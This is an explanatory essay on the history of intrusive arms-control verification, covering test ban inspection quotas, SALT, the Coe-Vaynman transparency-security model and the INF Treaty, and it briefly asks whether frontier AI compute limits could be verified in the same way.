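# When great powers accepted intrusive verification of their strategic programs, and whether AI could meet the same conditions

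## What is intrusive verification, and why did great powers refuse it for so long?

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states build, test or deploy, and verification means checking whether the parties keep to those limits. A government can do much of this from outside the other side's borders, with satellites and other sensors. Intrusive verification uses access to a state's own sites, equipment or records to check what can't be seen from outside.

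Great powers have mostly refused intrusive verification. From 1946 until the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union rejected nearly every proposal to put foreign inspectors near its weapons. The United States made most of those proposals but had private doubts about letting Soviet inspectors in. But France, and later Britain, accepted European inspectors at their civil nuclear plants, and from 1988 Washington and Moscow opened missile bases, factory gates and eventually chemical weapons depots to each other's inspectors or to international staff.

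Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in these cases. To limit frontier AI (the most capable models of the day and the work of building them), countries would need some way to check how a rival uses its compute, the chips and processing that train and run the models. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) worked through one possible deal, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above an agreed amount of computation.

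### From satellites to inspections on demand

The least intrusive way to verify a treaty is to watch from outside the other side's territory, using a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, such as seismometers that detect distant nuclear tests. Diplomats call these tools national technical means. Two Soviet foreign ministry officials, Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), valued them in *Verification*, an account of Soviet policy, because they intrude so little on military and commercial secrets. The officials also conceded that many states have no satellites, and that even excellent ones leave room for disputes about compliance.

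On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility, under rules fixed by a treaty. The host has usually declared the site beforehand, and the inspectors come to count or measure items or watch them being destroyed. Under portal monitoring, inspectors are stationed permanently at a factory's gates and perimeter to check what leaves it. Safeguards on nuclear material combine accounting, seals, cameras and inspections to check whether the material has been diverted from its declared use. Visits to declared sites are limited because a government that means to cheat will try to do it somewhere it has not declared.

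The most intrusive level of verification is the challenge inspection, which one party can demand at a site it suspects, whether or not the other side declared it. Such a site may well hold secrets unrelated to the treaty, so negotiators have paired challenge inspections with managed access, rules that let the inspected side shroud or withhold sensitive items while showing in other ways that it complies.

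It also matters who the inspectors work for. Party inspectors work for one treaty party and inspect another. Secretariat inspectors work for an international body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear material or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Most great-power bargains have relied on reciprocity, meaning each side accepts the access it demands of the other.

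### A refusal older than the Cold War

The United States and Britain, like the Soviet Union, resisted inspection. Kokeyev and Androsov point out that in 1926 American diplomats had orders to reject any inspection by foreign bodies or individuals. Moscow itself proposed on-site inspection two years later. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote a 1932 Admiralty memorandum warning that inspectors might discover how far British stocks of war material had dwindled. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this "the bareness of the cupboard". If the French saw it, they would stop believing Britain's promise to defend them against Germany.

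The Washington and London naval treaties succeeded in the same years because they needed no inspectors. Nobody could hide a battleship during the years it took to build. Aircraft and conscripts were harder to monitor because a factory or a reservist could switch from civilian to military use in weeks, and the powers reached no agreement on either.

After 1945, the United States was the one asking for intrusive verification. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", which would have let each country fly over the other's territory, and the Soviet leadership declined. According to Kokeyev and Androsov, the Soviets feared that photographs of their bases would help the United States, which had far more atomic weapons, to destroy those bases in a first strike.

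### Three inspections or seven

The talks on a nuclear test ban show that even limited access could be unacceptable. Seismic stations could record an underground explosion from far away, but American scientists held that the stations could not always distinguish one from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to send a team when a signal remained unexplained. According to Kokeyev and Androsov, the Soviet Union offered three such visits a year in July 1960, when the West was demanding 20.

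Late in 1962 the two sides misunderstood each other about the number of inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had mentioned two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the negotiator had said eight to ten, already down from twelve to twenty. Kennedy also offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site, as long as the inspectors could satisfy themselves that they had reached the right place. Khrushchev stayed at two or three and called even those a concession, because he considered inspection unnecessary.

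By April 1963 the gap was between three inspections and seven. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that it "should not be impossible to resolve", in a joint letter reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). The letter shows that they also disagreed about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to fix the quota and leave the procedures for later, while the Western leaders would not agree to a quota until they knew how an inspection would work. Their demands included the right to search an area of 500 square kilometres during each inspection.

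Khrushchev then withdrew the offer. On 15 July he told the American envoy Averell Harriman and the British minister Lord Hailsham in the Kremlin that he would not accept even one inspection. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman reported that he had passed on Kennedy's assurance that the United States had no thought of espionage. Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon in the room alone. When Harriman suggested that somebody might stay in the room, Khrushchev answered that the cat would have the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

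In August 1962 the United States and Britain had already proposed a narrower ban that needed no inspectors, covering tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August 1963. The ban left out underground tests, the only kind for which the West thought on-site inspection essential, and all three governments continued to conduct them.

A year earlier, the departing American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, had predicted that Khrushchev would accept one or two inspections at most and probably none, so the record does not really support blaming the failure to reach a complete test ban on a difference of four inspections a year. In cables reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Thompson described Khrushchev as obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but thought it "probably more important" that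 he wished to hide how weak he was. A state with few missiles has reason to conceal both their location and their number. The figures of three and seven inspections were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley is surely right that neither came from a seismologist.

### Why satellites sufficed for SALT

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range missiles without admitting inspectors. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a treaty on missile defences and an Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, and both relied solely on national technical means, such as satellites, to check compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

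The negotiators chose limits that satellites could check. The Interim Agreement capped launchers, meaning silos in the ground and launch tubes in submarines, and set no limit on warheads or bombers. Silos take a long time to dig and can't be moved, and Kokeyev and Androsov thought that satellites would have caught even one built in violation. The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on verifying the next agreement, defined verification as adequate if it protected the substance of the deal and American security, even if it missed some technical violations.

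The United States and the Soviet Union mostly did not limit what satellites could not check. The *Special SALT Brief* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, describes a failed attempt to restrict missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. The Americans wanted to limit testing and deployment, while the Soviets wanted to limit production and deployment and would not accept the on-site inspection that the Americans thought essential for checking such limits. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified by the United States, capped such missiles, but only with counting rules and visible design differences that let satellites distinguish types of launcher.

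The American "Freeze", a proposal that failed in 1964, would have held missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing numbers, under extensive on-site inspection. Moscow refused. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman show that American officials had also come to dislike the idea. Soviet inspectors might learn sensitive details of American warheads, but without on-site inspection Washington could not judge Soviet compliance. By the time of SALT, satellites could verify limits on launchers without inspectors, and Washington dropped its demand for access.

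Better satellites are only part of the explanation. The Soviet Union was well behind in 1964, and a freeze would have kept it there, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote. By 1972 it had reached parity, a rough equality in the capability at issue, so neither side expected openness to expose a decisive weakness or take away a decisive lead. Satellites improved and the Soviet Union caught up over the same eight years, so comparing 1964 with 1972 cannot show how much each change contributed.

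### When no level of access will do

Coe and Vaynman see one general obstacle behind these episodes. They start by asking why two governments that could foresee the result of an arms race don't agree to that result and save the expense of arming. The usual explanation is that they fear secret cheating. But a state can make cheating visible by letting in the other side's inspectors, so a full explanation must also include why states refuse to do so.

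Their model has two states. B may arm. A watches, and in every round either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or does something costly, such as going to war or arming in response. An attempt to arm costs B an amount $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$; if it fails, A detects it with probability $\tau$. A deal that keeps B closed to inspectors is possible when

$$\delta[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\geq\; -k+\delta\lambda(W-V)$$

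Here $S$ is what the two sides save by avoiding both conflict and arming, which is the most that A can offer B for good behaviour. B loses that reward if its attempt to arm succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. $W$ is what B could expect once armed, $V$ is what B gets if the deal collapses, and $\delta$ is the weight of the next round relative to the present one. The left-hand side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right-hand side is the expected gain from it.

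As an invented example, suppose the whole dispute is worth 100, conflict would leave A with 80 and B with 10, and an armed B could expect 70. Suppose also that an attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 1 and succeeds one time in ten, and that $\delta$ is 0.99. A must then detect about 44 percent of failed attempts. If satellites can detect that many, B doesn't have to admit inspectors. If satellites detect only 20 percent, B does have to admit them, and what they learn may also help A to fight. This adds a second condition, which on these figures is that A's expected value from conflict must stay below about 85. If the necessary access raised it to 90, no division of the 100 would hold both states to the deal, because either A would gain by exploiting what it had learned or B would gain by shutting inspectors out and arming.

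The transparency-security trade-off is that access that reassures a rival about compliance can also teach it things it could use in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and monitoring never has to be perfect. But if the trade-off is severe for either side, one government needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give.

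How much a state risks by accepting inspection depends on the weapon and its surroundings. Weapons that are small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods require more inspection, and each inspection is riskier if other secrets are kept in the same building. Inspectors verifying a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, would visit a few large, slow plants, while those verifying a ban on turning that material into weapons might have to go through many military bases. Open societies also have less to lose, since outsiders already know much of what an inspector would find.

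The main rival explanation is domestic politics. Daley, drawing on the work of the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, relates that American opponents of a test ban pointed out that a cheat might muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. The possibility was real, but how much it mattered depended on generous assumptions about geology and engineering, and opponents could use any remaining doubt to demand more monitoring. Coe and Vaynman answer that without the trade-off, both governments could adopt whatever level of monitoring their most suspicious faction wanted. That works if the faction names a level and sticks to it, but a faction that wants no treaty has reason to keep demanding more.

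### What the superpower documents show

The strongest evidence for the theory is that governments recognized the problem it describes. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 estimate in which the CIA observed that freer inspection would leave the Soviets less room to conceal but put more American secrets at risk. The agency then tried to work out, field by field, which side would learn more. A 1959 Soviet disarmament proposal described the same contradiction from the Soviet side. That year Moscow also accepted on-site inspection in the Antarctic Treaty, where inspectors would be far from its weapons. A government opposed to inspectors on ideological grounds would be unlikely to have agreed to that.

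American enthusiasm for inspection was partly for show. Washington sometimes proposed access that it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and give it the moral high ground. When Soviet leaders began to accept in 1986 and 1987, American officials found reasons to ask for less, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles included narrower inspections than Washington had first proposed. Coe and Vaynman count the treaty as their clearest success, a deal that became possible once both governments judged the trade-off to be mild.

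The theory depends on how dangerous leaders judge inspection to be, and that judgment can change while the weapons stay much the same. Kokeyev and Androsov call Soviet caution understandable before parity and "an anachronism" afterwards, which would mean that Moscow refused for more than a decade out of habit and distrust. They were serving a government that had just reversed the policy and had reason to think poorly of its predecessors. Still, their account fits the dates better than military risk alone does. The question remains partly open because so few internal Soviet papers are available for the earlier decades.

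Either way, refusing inspections is poor evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, after it had given up its banned weapons programs, because the visits exposed Saddam Hussein's personal security to the United States, which was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

### Five cases of access

Great powers did open some of their strategic programs under the five arrangements below. Unlike the other four, Cooperative Threat Reduction is an American aid program that makes access a condition of funding.

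| Arrangement | Dates | Who inspected whom | What the inspectors could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | In force from 1958; Britain joined in 1973 | European Commission inspectors in member states, including France and Britain | Civil nuclear plants, material and accounts |
| INF Treaty | Signed 1987; inspections 1988–2001 | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, each other | Missile bases, elimination sites, the gates of one factory on each side |
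| START | START I 1994–2009; New START 2011–2026 | The United States and Russia, each other; under START I also Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Bases for long-range missiles, submarines and bombers |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | From 1991; umbrella agreement with Russia lapsed in 2013 | American officials and contractors in Russia and other former Soviet states | Dismantling sites and parts of the weapons storage system that American money paid for |
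| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed 1993; in force from 1997 | OPCW inspectors in all member states | Declared weapons stores, destruction plants and chemical factories; other sites on challenge |

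## Why did the Soviet Union accept inspectors in 1986 and 1987, and why did Washington then ask for less?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was the first to open American and Soviet missile bases to each other's inspectors. It covered ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying one such missile, the SS-20, which was mobile, carried three warheads and could hit Western Europe from Soviet soil. NATO decided in 1979 to seek talks while preparing to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in five European countries. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed that neither superpower keep any missiles of this kind. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived, and returned in March 1985, according to the official American history, the Arms Control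 and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988). The early rounds had failed over whether NATO should have such missiles at all, so they showed little about how much inspection Moscow would accept.

### Stockholm came first

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in the month the talks resumed. On 15 January 1986 he published a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons. The plan surprised the Reagan administration, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that collects declassified records. In a passage quoted by Kokeyev and Androsov, Gorbachev said the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection alongside national technical means and was ready to agree on "any other additional verification measures".

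Soviet negotiators did not immediately act on the January statement. In February 1986 the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, proposed a draft at the long-running Vienna talks on troop levels in Europe. A State Department briefing paper objected that the draft would let a state refuse an inspection. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, finds the same gap between what Soviet diplomats said and what they did across Soviet diplomacy in the months after the statement.

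The gap began to close in September 1986, when 35 states that had been negotiating in Stockholm since January 1984 agreed on ways to make military exercises in Europe less alarming. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Europe Security Pact Approved*, each state had to announce exercises of at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks 42 days ahead, and admit observers to any with more than 17,000 troops. A government that suspected an unannounced build-up could demand to inspect the area from the air, and the host had to supply an aircraft within 12 hours. No country had to accept more than three of these inspections a year, each by a different state.

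The Stockholm agreement covered troops and tanks in the field, which were far less secret than missiles or the factories that built them. Still, the Soviet Union had never before given foreign powers an automatic right to inspect military forces deep inside its territory. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze called this a "historical threshold" in a passage of his memoirs reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

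Hotta credits Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation in Stockholm, with getting the decision through. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West but at first had no concrete plan. Shevardnadze had no diplomatic experience when he replaced Andrei Gromyko, who had dominated foreign policy for decades, and he listened to his subordinates and gave negotiators more discretion. The three overcame opposition from the KGB and the military, after what Hotta describes as a quiet war between the foreign ministry and the General Staff. Hotta concludes that the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 was not decisive, although it discredited Soviet secrecy in the middle of the talks.

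### Separating the missiles from everything else

Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986 and came close to an agreement on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Each side would keep 100 warheads on these missiles, none of them in Europe. The Soviets also agreed in principle to exchange data, let observers watch missiles being destroyed and allow on-site inspection of those that remained. But Gorbachev made all of this depend on limits to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence program, and Reagan refused. When negotiators met again in December, the Soviets were reluctant to discuss even how observers would watch the destruction.

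Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser to Gorbachev, made the case for dropping that condition in a memorandum of 25 February 1987. The National Security Archive (2019) finds it surprising that he did not base his argument on Soviet security. He wrote mainly about Washington, where he saw that the right dominated the administration and the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan. He argued that only a major initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. He was also thinking about Europe, where the Soviet Union was about to damage its image by resuming nuclear tests.

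The first of those tests took place on 26 February, and on the same day the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, agreed to negotiate on INF separately. Gromyko himself made the formal proposal, though Gorbachev's inner circle had probably settled the matter beforehand. Everyone present spoke in favour, including the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov. Inspection does not appear in the Archive's summary of the memorandum or the meeting. The Soviet leaders decided that they wanted a treaty soon, and American conditions for one were already well known.

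Gorbachev announced the decision two days later. By the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's count, this was at least the fourth time Moscow had linked INF to other issues or separated it from them, and American officials could not be sure it was the last.

### What Washington asked for in March

The United States presented a draft treaty on 4 March and added its verification terms on 12 March, after consulting the European countries that hosted its missiles. Because the draft still allowed each side 100 warheads, inspectors would have to distinguish legal missiles from illegal ones for as long as the treaty lasted. The two governments would tell each other how many missiles they had and where. Inspectors would check those declarations, watch missiles being destroyed and visit declared sites at short notice, and some would live beside the other side's missile facilities. The most intrusive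 provision would allow challenge inspections of undeclared sites.

*U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, a Los Angeles Times article, cited figures that officials gave privately: about 200 people from each country would be stationed at six to 14 facilities on the other's territory. Neither government could refuse a challenge inspection. One official conceded that the Soviets could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters, but the United States would then ask to see the KGB's, and the official expected Moscow to hold back because it had more to lose. Few American officials expected the Kremlin to accept the whole plan.

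Some in Washington were already wondering what would happen if the Soviet Union accepted inspectors. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (1987) quotes Secretary of State George Shultz on verification: "When it comes home to roost, it is a different matter." Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, thought the United States would gain on balance because Soviet society was much more closed. Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, saw value in monitoring factories but none in searching for hidden weapons. He said inspectors could search many secret sites without ever knowing whether they had found everything, and Soviet inspectors would be able to search American sites in return.

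### How far the Soviet offer went

Gorbachev had already warned American visitors that they might find him more demanding than Washington. When he met Shultz in Moscow on 14 April, he offered a verification regime that went further than the United States was prepared to go, according to the National Security Archive. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that evening's session records Shevardnadze as expecting "no particular problem on verification". But Gorbachev told the Politburo on 16 April that the conversation had been "good but empty".

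The Soviet draft treaty followed within two weeks. A history published by the Federation of American Scientists dates it to 23 April, the opening day of the new round in Geneva, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency dates it to 27 April. It contained most of the measures the Americans had proposed but left out two major ones, inspections to check the initial declarations and challenge inspections of suspect sites. Some of its other provisions went further than the American draft, including access to training grounds and test ranges, American bases in third countries, and private factories working for the government.

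The two sides were still far apart on suspect sites in June. The United States wanted a fixed number of compulsory inspections of any facility that either government owned or operated, on its own territory or in the countries hosting its missiles. The Soviet Union wanted access to American bases in any third country and, in countries hosting American missiles, to any site in the deployment areas, whoever owned it. Soviet spokesmen were telling the public that their approach was more intrusive, but their negotiators in Geneva had presented only one article on the basic elements and could not explain parts of it.

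The National Security Archive's summary that Moscow accepted an American proposal for inspections at "any time and place" goes too far. Gorbachev surprised the Americans by how readily he accepted the principle, but Soviet negotiators took months to turn it into terms. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote its history for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee while the committee was considering the treaty, so it had good reason to stress what American persistence had achieved. But the history compares the drafts in detail and lists the points on which the Soviets asked for more. In *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, four former American officials (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) similarly recall that the United States almost always made the demands on verification and that the Soviets often resisted, though they eventually made unprecedented concessions.

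### The American retreat

On 22 July Gorbachev agreed to give up the last 100 warheads. The treaty would now abolish all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles in the INF range, in Asia as well as Europe. This concession removed one of the main obstacles to an agreement, just as the administration was becoming less enthusiastic about inspectors.

In the summer of 1987, Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, acknowledged to defence reporters that the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories was a problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987) reports that the plans under consideration included challenge inspections at two hours' notice and six resident teams of 100 inspectors each. The intelligence agencies were divided over letting the inspectors in, and some wanted exemptions.

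In August Reagan approved a much narrower proposal, which officials described to the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification*). The United States would no longer demand continuous inspection of the plants where the Soviets built, assembled and maintained missiles, and it would sharply limit challenge inspections. The CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, which was responsible for American nuclear warheads, had all insisted on keeping Soviet challenge inspectors out of areas where they might see sensitive intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany objected to challenge inspections of suspected American missile sites close to their own sensitive bases.

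These objections were mostly about what inspectors would see on the way to the missiles or in the next building, rather than about the missiles that the treaty would abolish. The problem had existed from the start, but the government paid little attention to it while a Soviet refusal seemed likely. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington, told Time magazine that nobody had thought seriously about how Soviet inspections would affect American facilities. That is a little unfair to the intelligence agencies, since a CIA note to the agency's director in August 1985 had asked why anyone would want limits so sweeping that they needed on-site inspection, when the other party was a huge, hostile country "neurotic about secrecy". American officials later changed their minds in a similar way about inspections for chemical weapons.

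### Why a worldwide ban needed less access

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that these objections were the main reason for the change and the worldwide ban a secondary one. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency gave the Senate the same two reasons but listed the ban first. It said that after Gorbachev's concession, the administration reconsidered challenge inspections and weighed their benefits against the drawbacks of letting Soviet inspectors into sensitive facilities and private property.

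The complete ban was easier to verify than a limit would have been. If each side may keep 100 warheads, an inspector who finds an SS-20 learns little, because it may be one of the legal ones. The inspector needs an accurate, current count of every missile in production, storage and repair. Under a complete ban, any missile found after the deadline is a violation. A permitted force also needs factories, spare parts, training and test flights, all of which could hide work on an illegal one. A ban allows the parties to close the assembly and maintenance plants and stop the tests, which makes a secret stock harder to keep in working order.

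American officials had made this argument before they needed it to justify asking for less. On 14 April in Moscow, Shultz asked the Soviets to consider how complicated and expensive intrusive inspection would be if each side kept some missiles. He was trying to persuade them to give up the last 100 warheads. Four months later, his government used the same reasoning to drop some of the inspections it had sought.

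The argument applies better to factories than to suspect sites. A ban makes hidden missiles illegal but doesn't help anyone find them, and Carlucci had admitted over the summer that the United States did not know how many missiles the Soviets might be holding in reserve. Even for factories, the timing fits the argument poorly. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explains that continuous monitoring no longer seemed essential once the two sides could agree to end production and flight tests. That became possible only when they agreed, at a meeting in Moscow on 22 and 23 October, to destroy the missiles within three years instead of five. Washington had withdrawn its demand two months earlier. It may have been anticipating the result, since it had wanted both the production ban and the shorter timetable, but the sequence supports the officials who gave the agencies' objections as the main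 reason.

Much of the internal American record is still closed. In May 2026, the State Department still listed the INF volume in its Reagan-era series of historical documents as awaiting clearance, so the best evidence of who said what that August is still what officials told reporters at the time.

### The factory gates come back

In October, shortly before the Moscow meeting, the Soviets disclosed that inspectors could not easily tell the first stage of the banned SS-20 from that of the SS-25 by eye. The SS-25 was a long-range missile that the treaty did not cover. The Soviet Union assembled it at Votkinsk, where it had also assembled the SS-20, so the plant could go on building the banned missile while appearing to build only the permitted one.

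Soviet negotiators proposed to solve this with portal monitoring, originally an American idea, which would let the United States station inspectors permanently at the gates of the Votkinsk plant. Washington accepted, and in return let Soviet inspectors monitor a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made stages for the Pershing II.

At the Moscow meeting, Carlucci named exceptions to suspect-site inspections as a problem the experts still had to work on. Shultz called verification perhaps the most serious group of issues left, according to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December allowed inspectors to visit declared sites at a few hours' notice, but not to inspect anywhere at any time. The Americans had insisted on the short notice. The Soviets had wanted more time to prepare, and had at first assumed that inspectors would count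 only the missiles they were shown. Washington had reduced the number of places inspectors could enter, but it pressed hard for the right to search those places properly.

### What Moscow hoped to gain

The change of leadership explains the timing best. Within 18 months of taking office, Gorbachev had agreed in Stockholm to foreign inspection, and Hotta shows that Gorbachev and his allies had to overcome institutions that still opposed it. Another leader might well have sided with the General Staff. But the change of leadership does not show what the new leaders hoped to gain.

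One explanation is that the treaty removed the Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet targets within minutes. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet leaders considered them the most threatening weapons they faced, and the Soviet military supported the treaty for that reason, despite strong opposition to including shorter-range missiles. Bohlen and colleagues conclude that Moscow preferred losing all its own INF missiles to living with the Pershing II and the American cruise missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice the 846 that the United States destroyed.

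The Pershing II only partly explains why Moscow accepted inspectors, because when the first of the missiles arrived in 1983, the Soviets left the talks. Moscow also saw no important technical need for inspectors in removing the missiles. Washington insisted on them for political reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* argued that years of accusations about Soviet violations, many of them from Reagan, had persuaded the American public that only on-site inspection could prevent cheating. Any treaty he signed therefore had to include extensive inspections. If Moscow wanted the missiles gone before he left office, it had little choice but to agree.

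There is less direct evidence that economic strain was a reason. Bohlen and colleagues write that Gorbachev questioned his country's military spending when the economy was in such trouble. The National Security Archive's summaries of the decisions on INF don't mention that concern, and the arguments they record are about American politics, European opinion and the missiles themselves. Gorbachev next hoped to sign a treaty in 1988 that would halve long-range nuclear weapons, and he was also proposing to cut conventional forces in Europe by a quarter. The economic case for these larger reductions was much stronger, and an INF treaty might lead to them. Fear of nuclear war may also have mattered to the public and to both leaders.

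Perhaps Gorbachev was calling an American bluff. Time reported that some hard-liners in Washington had seen the demand for strict inspection as a way to make the Soviets reject a treaty. If so, Gorbachev defeated the plan by agreeing, and the Soviet demand for access to private American factories and to bases around the world looks designed to embarrass Washington. But not everyone in Washington was bluffing. A Pentagon verification expert insisted in March that "we're not afraid of the Soviets saying yes", and the United States kept pressing for thorough inspections of declared sites until the end. The Soviet proposal for Votkinsk is also hard to explain as a response to a bluff. Washington had by then stopped asking to watch missile factories, so Moscow could have claimed credit for openness without accepting inspectors at its own.

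### Parity and the lost decade

Kokeyev and Androsov argue that Soviet caution made sense only until the two countries reached parity around 1970. Votkinsk gives their argument some support. Khrushchev had been hiding weakness, but in 1987 his successors could let Americans stand outside a plant assembling a current long-range missile, because nothing they learned there would make the Soviet Union look weak.

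Parity in long-range weapons allowed the Soviet Union to give up its large lead in INF missiles. Bohlen and colleagues call the Soviet long-range arsenal "strategic insurance" because it could still deter the United States, Britain, France and China after the shorter-range missiles were gone. This insurance also made inspection safer. Most of what the inspectors would see was awaiting destruction, so a rival would learn little of military use from it.

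Yet the Soviet Union had been insured in this way since the early 1970s. Kokeyev and Androsov admit that it could have agreed to more effective verification then. They point to a 1976 treaty on peaceful underground nuclear explosions, which provided for access to the explosion sites but which neither country had ratified. They blame the delay on a bias that grew out of the 1950s, when Western insistence on inspection looked to Moscow like a pretext for spying. Both governments were also competing for public approval, so the more one pushed an idea, the more the other resisted it. By the two officials' account, the bias outlasted the American lead and persisted until a new generation of politicians took power after 1985.

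This account is convincing but incomplete, because it attributes the delay entirely to Soviet psychology. For much of the 1970s the Soviet Union also had little reason to accept inspectors, because it could have the SALT agreements without them. Mobile missiles such as the SS-20 made it harder to do without inspectors, because satellites might lose track of launchers that could move. Then the Reagan administration, which considered the old standard of verification too weak, made strict on-site inspection a condition of any new agreement. By 1987, continuing to refuse inspectors would have left the Pershing II in West Germany and put at risk the deeper cuts Gorbachev wanted to negotiate next.

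## How much did fear of nuclear war matter?

In the 1980s, leaders in both Moscow and Washington dreaded a nuclear war, and by the end of the decade each country's inspectors were working at the other's missile bases. Fear may have contributed, since two rivals who fear the same catastrophe have a reason to accept inspectors they would otherwise refuse. But a leader can dread war and still refuse inspectors, so evidence that leaders were afraid doesn't show that fear changed anyone's position on verification.

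### Six minutes' warning

Soviet fears centred on the Pershing II. In January 1983 Yuri Andropov, who had become Soviet leader two months earlier, told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that the missile could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. A missile fired from the United States took thirty minutes. Andropov also worried about accidents, saying that the person at the button could be "a drunken American sergeant or a drug addict", according to the National Security Archive (2018), which has collected Soviet documents from 1983.

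NATO's experts put the Pershing II's flight time at 15 to 20 minutes. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) attributes the difference from the Soviet estimate to Soviet warning systems, which could confirm a launch only about ten minutes after it happened. By either estimate, the Soviet leadership would have had a few minutes to decide what to do. Some American specialists thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy to destroy that leadership in a surprise attack, but *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* (Savranskaya and Blanton) says the Soviets never believed them. While preparing for the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev called the missiles "a gun pressed to our temple".

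This fear helps explain why Moscow wanted a treaty, but it is harder to connect with Moscow's acceptance of inspectors. In an interview with the Moscow Times (Lifflander 2012, *Q&A*), Gorbachev discussed the two separately. He said the missiles had raised the risk of an accidental war. He remembered inspection as an American request, and his answer was "If you want control, OK", as long as it was strictly reciprocal and the Americans accepted the same at their factory in Utah. He was speaking twenty-five years later, but his account agrees with the negotiating record.

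### Able Archer

Every autumn NATO ran an exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In November 1983 they used new message formats and simulated a move from normal readiness to general alert. Soviet intelligence officers were already looking for signs of an attack. Andropov, then head of the KGB, had told them in 1981 that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. They were also warned, in instructions from February 1983, that the West might disguise such a strike as manoeuvres.

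Historians agree that some Soviet forces went on alert during the exercise but disagree about why. Much of the case that the danger was real came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He described a telegram from Moscow suggesting that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Europe, later wrote that the Soviet 4th Air Army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots had advised against raising American readiness in response. According to the National Security Archive, a presidential advisory board praised him for this in 1990, after more than 75 interviews. The board also concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

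*The War Scare That Wasn't*, by Miles, gives the fullest rebuttal, drawing on the archives of the former Warsaw Pact countries. The Politburo held an emergency meeting in September 1983 after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but at its two meetings after Able Archer it discussed mostly domestic business. East German and Czechoslovak officers knew the script of the exercise and reported on it calmly. The Warsaw Pact alert ended on 9 November, the day the script turned to the use of nuclear weapons, when anyone who feared a disguised attack should have been most alert. Nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram in the archives.

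Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces, gave testimony that supports both sides. He told one interviewer that his forces had gone on combat alert and that the chief of the General Staff was following the exercise constantly. He told another that Soviet commanders knew it was an exercise. Both statements can be true, because an army may take precautions against an attack it doesn't expect.

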